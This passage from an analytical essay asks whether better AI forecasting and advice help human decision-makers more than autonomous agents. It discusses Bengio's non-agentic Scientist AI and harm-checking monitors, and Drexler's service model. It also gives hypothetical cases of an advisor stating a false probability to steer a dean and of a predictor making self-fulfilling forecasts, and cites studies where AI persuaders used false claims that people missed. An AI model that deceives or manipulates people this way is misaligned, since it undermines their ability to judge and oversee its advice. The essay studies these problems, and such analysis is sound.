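$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D).$$

Suppose a student's record fits two theories equally well. If the student failed because of an illness that is now over, the chance of dropping out is 10 percent, and if the student has lost interest, it is 50 percent. The average is $0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.5=0.3$, or 30 percent. A model trained by ordinary methods can settle on one theory and confidently report 10 or 50 percent.

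Several parts of the design are meant to keep the AI from having goals. Training would use a fixed set of data and would never reward the AI for what happened after it gave an answer. Each question would have one correct probability, so the AI couldn't choose between equally good answers according to their effects. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which avoids predictions that come true only because people believe them. Finally, longer theories would start with lower probabilities, so ten extra bits of description would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any evidence comes in. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect theories with hidden goals, which take longer to describe, to be less probable than theories without them.

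*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a formal argument. In it, the training data mostly record that somebody made a claim, and the AI has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. It would learn that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is accelerating upwards without having to believe the claim. It could also state the hypotheses behind an answer in ordinary sentences, which is part of what the minister needs from the stock-market predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge, since a model might contain beliefs that it can't express in words.

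Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Before training, some share of the possible predictors at each level of accuracy is dangerous. The bound is the largest such share multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes and nothing in training rewards the harm.

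They imagine the predictor checking a mental-health chatbot during 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given dangerous mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be $(10^{-2})^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. This figure is only meant to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single flaw could cause many of the mistakes, so the real share could be far larger. They haven't established that the share is small in specific cases, and they list requirements for sorting the training data but don't give a finished method.

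### Turning the predictor into an agent

Even if the predictor has no goals, someone can write a program that uses it to pursue one. The program queries the predictor for what a skilled student adviser would do next to keep a particular student enrolled, sends the suggested email, adds the student's reply to the next query, and repeats. The predictor still has no goals or memory of its own, but the program supplies both, so together they are an agent.

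Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves and accept that it would work. A bad actor could build it deliberately, and a user could build it by accident. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI estimate whether answering a question would cause harm, and withholding the answer if the risk is too high. The copy doing the checking would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. They also call for security around access to the AI, laws, and international treaties, because they don't think technical measures would be enough.

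The guarantees in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cover only goals that arise inside the predictor. Developers could still make the predictor part of an agent. Any goals would then be in the surrounding code, where people could inspect them, and the predictor would check proposed actions for harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to later work.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a powerful predictor might have hidden goals, but a weak answer to the fungibility argument. Checking an agent's actions is one of the main uses that Bengio and colleagues have in mind. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch while a Scientist AI predictor forecasts the likely consequences. People can block bad actions if a predictor can estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. But such a predictor can usually also estimate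 how likely the action is to succeed, which lets an agent choose effective actions. The 2025 paper even suggests that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its safeguards, would be a good starting point for a safer general agent.

There may still be less transfer than with other training methods, since the predictor would get no practice at carrying out tasks. Whoever controls it could also refuse to let agents use it. But that protection depends on the model staying secure and on nobody else building a similar one.

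Part of the proposal could also help agents a lot. Bengio and colleagues hope their system can learn from much less real-world data than current language models need. Their example is Go, where the rules fit on one page of code but playing well takes a large neural network. A program that has the rules can generate as many practice games as it needs. They want the system to learn similarly compact theories of the real world and use them to generate training data. If this worked, other developers could presumably use the method to train agents that learn unfamiliar jobs quickly. Even if Scientist AI itself were perfectly safe, it could then advance acting as much as understanding.

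### Separate services

Eric Drexler had earlier proposed a different kind of separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected that studies of very advanced AI usually imagined it as the mind of a rational agent, and suggested thinking about AI systems as services that perform tasks. According to the summary in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), one service might provide a model of the world, another might make plans and a third might make decisions. Each would have limited resources and pursue only a short-term goal.

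In the college's case, a forecasting service would return "30 percent" and do nothing more. It would have no goal that depended on whether the student stayed. Another service could draft a support plan, and the dean could review the forecast before passing it on.

This keeps the forecaster from pursuing long-term goals, but it makes reuse easier. One service can use another's output as input, so services that are each limited can be very competent together. Drexler's main safety concern was large collections of services rather than a single agent. People might well find it easier to inspect or restrict what passes between separate services. But a developer building an agent could connect it to the best forecasting service available, so the design gives no reason to think better forecasts would help people more than agents.

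### Judgment that is hard to score

If good forecasting can't be separated from having goals, the difference in feedback matters more. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that coding agents are so good partly because it is easy to find out what works. Forecasts can also be scored against what happens. It is much harder to tell whether a new way of thinking about a problem has clarified it or only feels satisfying. Very long-run forecasts can be scored in principle, but the answers arrive too late to train on.

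Existing models have enough general good sense to make tools for such questions fairly useful. Developers run into trouble when they try to make the tools excellent but can't tell whether the tools are improving. Human judges can help, but they become relatively more expensive as AI does more of the other development work, and they can reward the wrong thing. Forethought warns of "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools lead people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing.

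The skills that are easiest to test will tend to improve first, and many of them are useful for building and acting. Accurate forecasting, for example, is among the easier kinds of judgment to improve and one of the easiest for an agent to reuse. Anyone who wants understanding to come first has to work against that tendency.

Wei Dai asked a similar question about whether AIs could reason well where data are scarce without becoming more capable in general. In reply, Goldhaber named three possible routes. One of them, changing how models learn so that they need less data, does the least to address the worry about general capability, because it is the step that prompted that worry.

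He also suggested investing in data and feedback on reasoning that is hard to score. Forethought similarly proposes collecting human judgments about what wise decisions look like. This approach favors understanding over acting more selectively than a general improvement in learning does. Training a model on well-judged arguments about land reform might also make it a better agent, but that is less obvious. Goldhaber was enthusiastic about the idea but had no examples ready.

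The remaining route is to build systems around existing models, such as structured debates between them. Goldhaber thought such systems were less likely to improve the models' capabilities directly. If the models were left unchanged, there would be no transfer, only the possibility of reuse. An hour-long debate would suit a government considering a treaty much better than it would suit most agents, but an agent with one very important decision could also wait an hour.

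### Beating "no advantage"

To refute the "no advantage" claim, supporters of this position have to identify work that helps advised people more than it helps agents. Finnveden's advice about industry suggests comparing each gain with what would have happened without the work, which can change which group benefits more.

The improved dropout forecast saved a competent agent 120 per student, and saved staff who followed the advice 60 percent of the time an average of 72. With 100 such students a year in each setting, agents gain 12,000 a year and staff gain 7,200. If both gains last equally long, "no advantage" holds. But if companies would have given agents an equally good forecaster one year later anyway, and nobody would have built one for the staff, the project adds only 12,000 in total for agents, while it adds 14,400 for staff by the end of the second year.

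These numbers are made up, and changing them can easily reverse the result. If the project discovers a general learning method that companies would have taken five more years to find, it adds 60,000 for agents, and the staff need nine years to overtake them. The comparison also treats an agent's gain as good. If the agent is dangerous, bringing its abilities forward by even one year could do harm that far outweighs everything the staff ever save.

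Elicitation comes closest to meeting this standard, because an agent that already acts on what it knows gains little when people get access to the same knowledge. For work that gives models new abilities, supporters need to show that most of the improvement is in judgment and that the models don't get much better at acting. Finnveden's four differences are a reason to expect some gap between judgment and acting, but they don't measure its size.

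## The case that advising a person is partly a skill of its own

Even if agents can use every improvement in forecasting and planning, an advisor must also communicate a good plan to a particular person, who has their own aims and habits and may not follow it. The skills that an agent working alone could most plausibly do without are finding out the person's payoffs, noticing what they already know, conveying the right degree of confidence, choosing advice they can carry out, and leaving them able to judge the advice.

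### What the person wants and knows

A dean who has never put a number on the harm of losing a student can still say whether it would be better to support ten students needlessly than to lose one who could have stayed. If the answer is yes, losing that student is more than ten times as bad as supporting one needlessly, so the threshold for offering support is a chance of dropping out below one in eleven. Finding a question like this takes some skill, and the advisor first has to notice that a payoff is missing, which language models sometimes fail to do. An agent needs the same skill whenever its instructions leave the payoffs vague, though probably less often than an advisor does.

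Advisors, more than autonomous agents, need to notice what the person already knows. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reviews several workplaces where staff had information that the software lacked. Alibaba's warehouse software recommended a box for each order without allowing for items that fold or squash, so packers could sometimes use a smaller one. Merchants at a car parts retailer overrode a forecasting tool 71 percent of the time. Their overrides cut profitability by nearly 6 percent overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little data on those. A good advisor would have asked the merchants about the newer products and persuaded them not to override the tool on the older ones.

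The advisor also has to avoid simply agreeing with the person. Advice improves accuracy most when the advisor forms an independent judgment, but people often tell the advisor their own conclusion first. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people are more likely to do this when they have thought hard about the decision before asking. Suppose the dean says the student will probably be fine, and the advisor lowers its forecast to match. If the dean then averages the two estimates, the dean's hunch counts twice. An agent that collects opinions can make the same mistake, but it controls how it combines them.

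### How confident to sound

An agent needs well-calibrated probabilities, but nobody else has to believe them. An advisor's probability matters only if it affects what the person does. Psychologists measure this with the "weight of advice", the share of the distance that people move from their own first estimate towards the advisor's:

$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

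*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly paired people with a good or a poor advisor on general knowledge questions. On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.52 when it came from good advisors and 0.26 when it came from poor ones.

A difference of this size could change the college's decision. Suppose the dean thinks a student has a 3 percent chance of dropping out and the advisor correctly says 25 percent. If the dean gives the advisor's forecast a weight of 0.52, the dean's estimate rises to 14.4 percent, which is above the 9.1 percent threshold for offering support. With a weight of 0.26, it rises only to 8.7 percent, and the dean doesn't offer support. The forecast is equally good in both cases, but it helps the student only if the dean can tell that it is good.

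People are not very good at weighing advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants adjusted for how confident the advisor was, but not enough. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that information about an advisor's quality was the strongest predictor of how much people used the advice. So people may make little use of an accurate advisor if they have heard that it is bad.

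An advisor that knows the dean will give its estimate a weight of only 0.26 could say 35 percent instead of 25. The dean would then end up at 11.3 percent and make the right decision, but based on a false number. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes research that treats recommendations in roughly this way, as a means of moving a decision towards the advisor's objective. An agent that wants something from the dean could do the same, so the ability to predict how people respond to a number is not specific to advisors. But an agent working alone doesn't need the ability to get a person to give an honest 25 percent the weight it deserves.

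### When the best plan is the wrong advice

Suppose plan A yields 100 if someone carries out its difficult second step and 0 if not, while plan B yields 60 regardless. An agent that can do the second step should choose A. But an advisor whose client carries out that step only half the time should recommend B, because A is worth $0.5\times 100=50$ on average. If the client carries out the step with probability $\theta$, A is worth $100\theta$ on average, so it is the better recommendation only when $\theta$ is above 0.6. An advisor could know exactly what each plan yields and still recommend the wrong one, because it also has to predict whether the client will carry out the step.

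Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a general version of this result. They consider decisions that take many steps, where a "policy" is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The person already has a policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and the advisor recommends another, $\pi_{\text{alg}}$. At each step the person follows the recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The policy that the person ends up carrying out is therefore a mixture:

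$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}.$$

$R(\pi)$ is the total expected payoff of a policy $\pi$, with later payoffs counting somewhat less. An agent should maximise $R(\pi_{\text{alg}})$, but an advisor should maximise $R(\pi_{\text{eff}})$. The two problems are the same when $\theta=1$, but otherwise can have different solutions.

Ignoring the difference can make advice worse than no advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example that could describe a doctor with an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor's usual practice is worth 0.5, and the recommended policy is worth 0.55 if the doctor always follows it. The new treatment goes well only if the doctor also handles the next step in the new way, and the doctor's habits at that step are harmful. A doctor who follows each instruction half the time gets only 0.275, and the recommendation beats no advice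 only if the doctor follows it more than 95 percent of the time. They also prove that for any adherence rate $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which recommending the best policy does worse than giving no advice, by an arbitrarily large margin.

That is a worst case, and the loss is often smaller. In a simulated problem about when to repair a machine, ignoring adherence reduced the achievable payoff by up to 13 percent if the operator's habit was never to repair it, and by up to 4 percent if the operator had better habits. Even with the operator whose habit was never to repair, there was no loss when they followed at least 88 percent of the advice. And if today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's situation, the best recommendation in the model doesn't depend on adherence. If the college is only deciding whether to offer support today, the advisor should recommend support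 whether the dean follows 60 percent of its advice or all of it. Adherence matters more when the advice is to start a tutoring programme that staff then have to keep going.

This exception assumes that people either follow the advice or do what they would have done before. But they might follow it badly. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) treats a driver's action as random, with probabilities that depend on the recommendation and the road. If a driver always brakes less hard than the car suggests, the car may have to suggest braking harder than would be ideal, even for a single decision. Adherence can also change over time. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) model patients whose willingness to follow a treatment app depends on what it recommended before and whether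 they did it. Such an app might work best by starting with an easy exercise, even if a harder one would do more good that day.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show that the best advice is the solution to an ordinary planning problem in which each action is replaced by a gamble between that action and the person's habit. An advisor can therefore use the same planning method as an agent, so a better planner helps both. An agent that often fails at difficult steps should reason this way too. If it fails at the second step of plan A half the time, it should also choose plan B. The advisor also needs to know about the person, in particular how often they follow advice and what they do when they don't.

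### Chess engines for weaker partners

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) directly compared playing strength with the ability to suit a partner. They built chess engines to play in teams with Maia, an engine that imitates human players. Their version of Maia plays at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with a small version of Leela, an open-source engine based on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

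In one form of the game, a coin toss before each move decided whether the strong or the weak engine would play it, and the two couldn't consult. A brilliant move can backfire in this form if the weak engine has to follow it up and can't. In another form, called "hand and brain", the strong engine chose which type of piece to move and the weak engine, Maia, chose the move.

The researchers tried three designs. One searched ahead using only Maia's evaluations and predicted moves. Another used Leela's evaluations but averaged them over what the weak and strong players might do in the next two turns. The third was Leela, trained further on games played in these teams. All three beat Leela's team in both forms of the game. The averaging engine did best in the coin-toss game, with 66.5 percent of the points, and the engine that searched with Maia's predictions did best in hand and brain, with about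 60 percent.

In ordinary chess against Leela, however, these two engines scored only 14 percent and 0.5 percent. A team with Maia in both roles lost to Leela's team, so the two engines weren't winning team games just because a weaker engine is a better match for Maia.

This is good evidence that the strongest player isn't always the best partner. The averaging engine is also close to the advisor that recommends plan B, since it combines a strong player's evaluations with a prediction of what its partner will do. But part of its advantage came from luring the weak player on the other team into mistakes. In hand and brain, the best engine made its own partner's moves slightly worse and seems to have gained by provoking errors from its opponents. That ability has nothing to do with helping anyone, and an agent competing against people could use it too.

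The skill was also fairly narrow. The averaging engine's median score fell to 53.3 percent when its partners imitated 23 particular people. Engines trained for Maia lost when they were given a partner of similar strength but a very different style. The experiment shows that suiting a weaker player is a separate skill, but since none of the partners were human, it doesn't show that these engines can suit people.

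### Do the best performers give the best advice?

Some evidence from humans comes from *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022), a series of studies with 8,693 participants that tested whether people who are good at a task also give better advice about it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people played six rounds of Word Scramble, a game in which they had 60 seconds to form as many words as possible from a board of letters, and then wrote advice for future players. The researchers randomly assigned another 2,085 people to continue after their first round either with advice from one of these players or without any.

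Advice helped, but advice from the best players helped no more on average than advice from other players. A similar study with darts found much the same. But people thought the best players' advice had helped them more, even though they knew nothing about who wrote it. Research assistants coded the advice for seven features. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was, and it was unrelated to how much the advice actually helped.

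The researchers suggest that skilled players may leave out basics that have become automatic for them, or may be poor at explaining. People may also be unable to act on a long list of suggestions in a short game. In *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, Young (2022) points out that the extra suggestions might have been more useful to players with more time to absorb them.

A more serious limitation is that these studies tested only advice on how to do something. Levari and his co-authors accept that a great investor who can't teach investing may still be worth listening to on what to buy. A dean who asks whether to support a student wants to know what to do, and a better forecast usually makes for better advice on that kind of question. The word game is more like the staff's next problem of how to talk to a student who has stopped coming to class.

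There are similar hints about AI advisors. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) found that the better models came close to expert human tutors on average, but the experts' largest relative advantage was in giving students something they could act on. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) studied personal advice and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure of advice quality, so the newer model's general improvements evidently hadn't made it better at this. However, both studies rated the quality of the advice and didn't measure what happened to people who took it, and the word game shows how much the two can differ.

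### Leaving the person able to judge

An advisor could do everything described so far and still leave the dean approving recommendations without understanding them. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People can't check for themselves even whether the protein will fold as the AI predicts. After enough answers like this, the AI's designers might require its plans to be understandable to people.

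But it is hard to specify what the AI should aim for. If it aims only to give people accurate predictions, it may choose predictions that come true because people hear them. A commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost. If the AI aims only for good outcomes, it may tell people something false to get them to act well. The advisor that says 35 percent when it believes 25 is a mild case of this. So in addition to accuracy and good outcomes, the AI needs to aim to leave people able to judge for themselves.

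An agent working alone has no use for this skill, because nobody decides whether to accept each of its plans. The skill becomes useful if people supervise the agent, since they can correct its mistakes more easily when they understand what it is doing. But the agent then needs the skill because being supervised makes it partly an advisor.

### Agents also have to deal with people

Very few useful agents work alone. An agent that looks after the college's students, for example, has to get them to come to tutorials. If good advising depends on skill with people, these agents can use that skill too. This is the best reply for someone who thinks better judgment benefits agents at least as much as people who receive advice.

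AI systems are already very good at persuading people, which is one part of dealing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers.

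| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations, but they still did not close the gap. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average and canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence, even though the canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

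This is strong evidence that agents can influence people, at least in text and over a short period. By about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an agent that needs someone to approve a purchase today doesn't need the effect to last.

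The study is much weaker evidence that AI systems have the skills of a good advisor. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also largely failed to notice false claims, since the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation ($r=0.05$) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

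The word game produced a similar pattern, in which people thought advice was better when there was more of it. So an advisor can probably get people to follow its advice more often by saying more, without finding out what they want or helping them judge the advice. This suggests that getting people to comply is a different skill from helping them follow good advice and reject bad advice. An agent can use the first skill but has much less use for the second, except when its own success depends on people choosing well.

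### When the advised party is another AI

An AI can also advise another AI instead of a person. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write advice for larger ones. The small model reads a task and writes advice, the larger model attempts the task with that advice, and the small model learns from how well the larger one does. The larger model, which they call the student, does not change during training.

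Results on a set of tax problems support the view that advising is a skill of its own. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8 percent right alone, 52.0 percent with an untrained advisor and 76.8 percent with a trained one. The advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini also raised the score of the much stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2 to 85.6 percent. Some of these gains could come from tax rules the advisor learned in training.

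That explanation works less well for another test, in which the advisor had to learn users' hidden preferences, such as how long each wanted a film review to be. Students with a trained advisor did better than students whose instructions stated everyone's preferences. The advisor had learned both the preferences and how to get a particular student to act on them. When GPT-5 replaced the original student, some of the results were worse because the advice had been tailored to the original.

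But these results also support the reply, because the one being advised can be an agent. On software repair tasks, a trained advisor cut the average number of steps Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took from 19.1 to 14.4, while the model still solved 61.2 percent of the problems. With an untrained advisor, it took about as few steps but solved only 52.6 percent. So even if advising is quite separate from acting, progress in advising can make agents better, because advisors can be reused to guide them.

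Anthropic sells a product of this kind, described in *The advisor strategy* (2026). A cheaper model runs the task and consults a stronger one when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably solve. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the small model Haiku scored 19.7 percent alone and 41.2 percent with the larger model Opus as its advisor. On a set of programming problems, the mid-sized Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher with the same advisor and cost 11.9 percent less. According to the product's documentation, *Advisor tool*, the benefit shrinks as the working model's ability approaches the advisor's.

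*Language and Experience* (2025) offers a little evidence on whether people or models gain more from the same sort of advice. People and models learned to play games, with or without guidance written by a model. The guidance raised people's scores on a normalised measure of learning by 0.15 and models' scores by 0.088. The larger gain suggests an advantage for people, though the two groups may have had different room to improve. The study also found that models process advice more reliably than people do on average.

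### What remains specific to people

Anthropic's product shows fairly clearly which parts of advising a person aren't needed when advising a model. The advisor automatically receives the whole record of the task, including every instruction and result so far, so it doesn't have to work out what the other model has seen. A dean can't forward their knowledge of a student like this, because some of it was never written down and the dean may not realise that it matters until somebody asks.

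It is also much easier to get a model to follow advice than a person. Anthropic suggests telling the model that does the work to "give the advice serious weight", to adapt if a step fails, and to ask the advisor again if the evidence points the other way. A developer can write these instructions once and test whether they work. An advisor to people has to earn the right amount of trust from each person, and may lose it after one visible mistake.

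No person has to understand the advice, either. If the advisor is Opus 5.5, the developer receives the advice only in encrypted form, while the model doing the work gets it in plain text. This is fine if the only aim is to finish the task, but it would defeat the purpose of advising a dean, who is supposed to remain responsible for the decision.

The other difference is how easily developers can train the skill. Asawa and colleagues calculated that training an advisor on 200 examples, with 20 passes through them and 8 attempts at each example per pass, takes 32,000 calls to the student model. They expected this to cost thousands of dollars with the most advanced models, so they used cheaper ones. To train an advisor on deans this way, a developer would need 32,000 decisions and would have to wait to see which college students left. A college with 100 at-risk students a year would take 320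 years to supply them. Simulated deans would be faster, but an advisor can do badly with partners unlike those it trained with, as the chess engines show. A company with millions of users could collect reactions quickly, but these would mostly show whether people liked the advice, which is a poor guide to whether it helped.

This makes the human part of advising harder to improve, but also a better target for someone who wants people to benefit more than agents. In the earlier made-up example, staff who followed the new recommendation 60 percent of the time captured 72 of a possible 120. If a better explanation raised that rate to 90 percent, they would capture 108, while an agent that already acts on the forecast would gain nothing. But the explanation would have to work by helping staff see that the forecast was right. If it only made them more compliant, they would follow a bad forecast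 just as readily.

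## Does a better forecast produce a better choice?

A dean who trusts a forecast still has to choose what to do, and so does an agent. If both choose perfectly, theory favours the fungibility argument, because better information can't make any ideal decision-maker worse off, whatever their goals. The statistician David Blackwell proved a precise version of this in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new proof that also covers signals with infinitely many possible values.

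### What better information is worth

Let $\theta$ be the unknown state of the world, such as whether a student would leave without support. A signal $\sigma$ produces the observation $s$ with probability $\sigma(s\mid\theta)$. An ideal decision-maker sees $s$, updates their probabilities and takes the best action $a$. With payoffs $u$, this earns on average

$$V(\sigma,u)=\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s].$$

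Another signal $\tau$ is a "garbling" of $\sigma$ if someone could produce it by adding noise to $\sigma$ without looking at the state:

$$\tau(t\mid\theta)=\sum_s g(t\mid s)\,\sigma(s\mid\theta).$$

Blackwell's theorem is that $\tau$ is a garbling of $\sigma$ if and only if $V(\sigma,u)\ge V(\tau,u)$ for every possible $u$. If $\tau$ is a garbling of $\sigma$, anyone who has $\sigma$ can add the noise themselves and then do whatever they would have done with $\tau$, so having $\sigma$ can't be worse. The less obvious half is that if $\tau$ is not a garbling of $\sigma$, then $\tau$ is the better signal for some decision.

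Blackwell's approach applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2022) start from it when they ask how to compare the value of different prediction algorithms, and they note that it puts no restrictions on preferences.

The gain is never negative, but it can be zero. Suppose the old forecaster gives every student in some group a 30 percent chance of dropping out, while a new one gives a third of them 70 percent and the rest 10 percent. At the college's original costs of 100 and 1,000, every student is above the 9.1 percent threshold under either forecaster, so the college supports them all and the new forecast saves nothing.

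Now suppose needless support also costs 1,000, perhaps because it takes up a place on a residential course. The threshold for offering support rises to 50 percent. With the old forecast, the college supports no one, at an expected cost of 300 per student. With the new one, it supports the 70 percent group, at an expected cost of 300 each, but not the others, at 100 each. The average is $\tfrac13\cdot 300+\tfrac23\cdot 100\approx 167$, so the same new forecast now saves about 133 per student.

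The general pattern comes from the lowest expected cost at each probability,

$$L(p)=\min\{(1-p)\,c_{FP},\;p\,c_{FN}\}.$$

The graph of expected loss under the best choice is a tent that rises in a straight line from zero to a peak at the threshold $p^*$, then falls in a straight line back to zero. Splitting one forecast into two replaces a point on the tent with a weighted average of two other points. If both points are on the same side of the peak, the average lies on the tent and the expected loss stays the same. The average falls below the tent only when the points are on opposite sides, so a better forecast reduces the expected loss only when it changes someone's choice.

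This complicates the "no advantage" claim. If the college has an agent send out cheap offers of help while the dean decides who gets the residential places, the new forecast is worth nothing to the agent and 133 per student to the dean. If they swapped jobs, the agent would get all of the benefit. Colleges might well automate the cheap decisions and leave the expensive ones to people, but the theorem doesn't cover who makes which decisions.

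Blackwell's condition is also stricter than accuracy as forecasting contests measure it. These contests often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A lower score is better, and a calibrated forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $p(1-p)$. Suppose a rival forecaster splits the same students into halves with risks of 55 and 5 percent.

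| Calibrated forecaster | Brier score | Saved per student at costs of 100 and 1,000 | Saved per student at costs of 1,000 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent for everyone | 0.210 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 percent for a third, 10 percent for the rest | 0.130 | 0 | 133 |
| 55 percent for half, 5 percent for the rest | 0.148 | 22.5 | 50 |

The 70/10 forecaster would win the contest, but a college with the original costs should prefer its rival, because only the rival identifies students who are safe enough to leave alone. Neither forecast is a garbling of the other, so which one is better depends on the decision. Ranking higher on a leaderboard therefore doesn't guarantee better choices, even for someone who makes no mistakes in using the forecast.

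### One predictor for many payoffs

Blackwell's decision-maker knows the true probabilities given the signal. Real forecasters have to estimate them from data, usually by minimising a particular loss, a formula for how bad each kind of error is. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) ask whether someone can train a predictor once, before knowing which decisions it will serve. The same estimate of how likely a person is to have an infectious disease might help decide both whether they should go for a stroll and whether they should go to work in a nursing home, where a mistake is much worse.

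Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which the best simple classifier weights the evidence differently for each ratio of false-positive to false-negative costs. Recalibrating the outputs of a classifier trained for one ratio therefore can't produce the best classifier for another.

Their solution is the omnipredictor. Take a family of losses $\mathcal{L}$ and a class $\mathcal{C}$ of rules that a user might otherwise have trained. A predictor $f$ is an omnipredictor if, for every loss $\ell$ in the family, there is a simple conversion $k_\ell$ from probabilities to actions such that

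$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,k_\ell(f(x)))]\;\le\;\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,c(x))]+\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the evidence, $y$ the outcome and $\varepsilon$ a small error. The conversion is essentially what someone would do if the predictor's outputs were true probabilities. For the college it is the threshold rule. A dean with any pair of costs can then do almost as well as if they had trained the best rule in $\mathcal{C}$ for exactly those costs.

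Gopalan and colleagues show that developers can build such a predictor through "multicalibration", which requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. Suppose a predictor gives a group of students a 30 percent chance of leaving. The group has equal numbers of commuters and residents, but half the commuters leave and only a tenth of the residents do. The forecast is calibrated for the whole group, but it is 20 percentage points too low for commuters and 20 points too high for residents. A multicalibrated predictor would have to correct this if commuting was among the features used to define its subgroups.

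The guarantee covers convex losses that satisfy a mild smoothness condition, which includes the college's two costs, but a multicalibrated predictor can fail for losses that aren't convex. The guarantee also only ensures that the predictor matches the best rule in $\mathcal{C}$, which isn't worth much if every rule in that class is poor. Later work also separates forecasting from choosing an action. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) defines an omnipredictor using the "Bayes act", the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct.

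Omnipredictors are good formal support for reuse because the developer doesn't need to know the user's payoffs, or whether the user is a dean or an agent. But the guarantee assumes that somebody converts the forecast into a decision correctly. A calculator will do this, while a language model that makes both the forecast and the decision might not.

### Models that contradict their own forecasts

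Yamin and colleagues tested this step on six small language models, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They wrote up ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects including medicine, finance, education and equipment failure. For each case, they asked the model five times for a probability, without mentioning any action or cost, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence and a decision to make, and the model again stated a probability and chose. They used five pairs of costs, with ratios from ten to one to one to ten, and described them in eight ways, such as a bet or an insurance policy.

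The design distinguishes between two faults. A model can change its probability when only the stakes have changed, or it can choose an action that doesn't follow from the probability it stated.

Both were common. When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer, and the larger models were hardly better. In the dropout case, a model making this error would put the risk at 30 percent and hold back anyway. With written reasoning, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen models made this error only 5 to 8 percent of the time, but the smaller models still made it 15 to 50 percent of the time.

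Mentioning the payoffs also shifted the models' probabilities by roughly 10 to 27 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for random variation between answers. The models often failed to notice when a cost was missing. When they answered directly, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Written reasoning or a worked example helped, but no model got above 87 percent.

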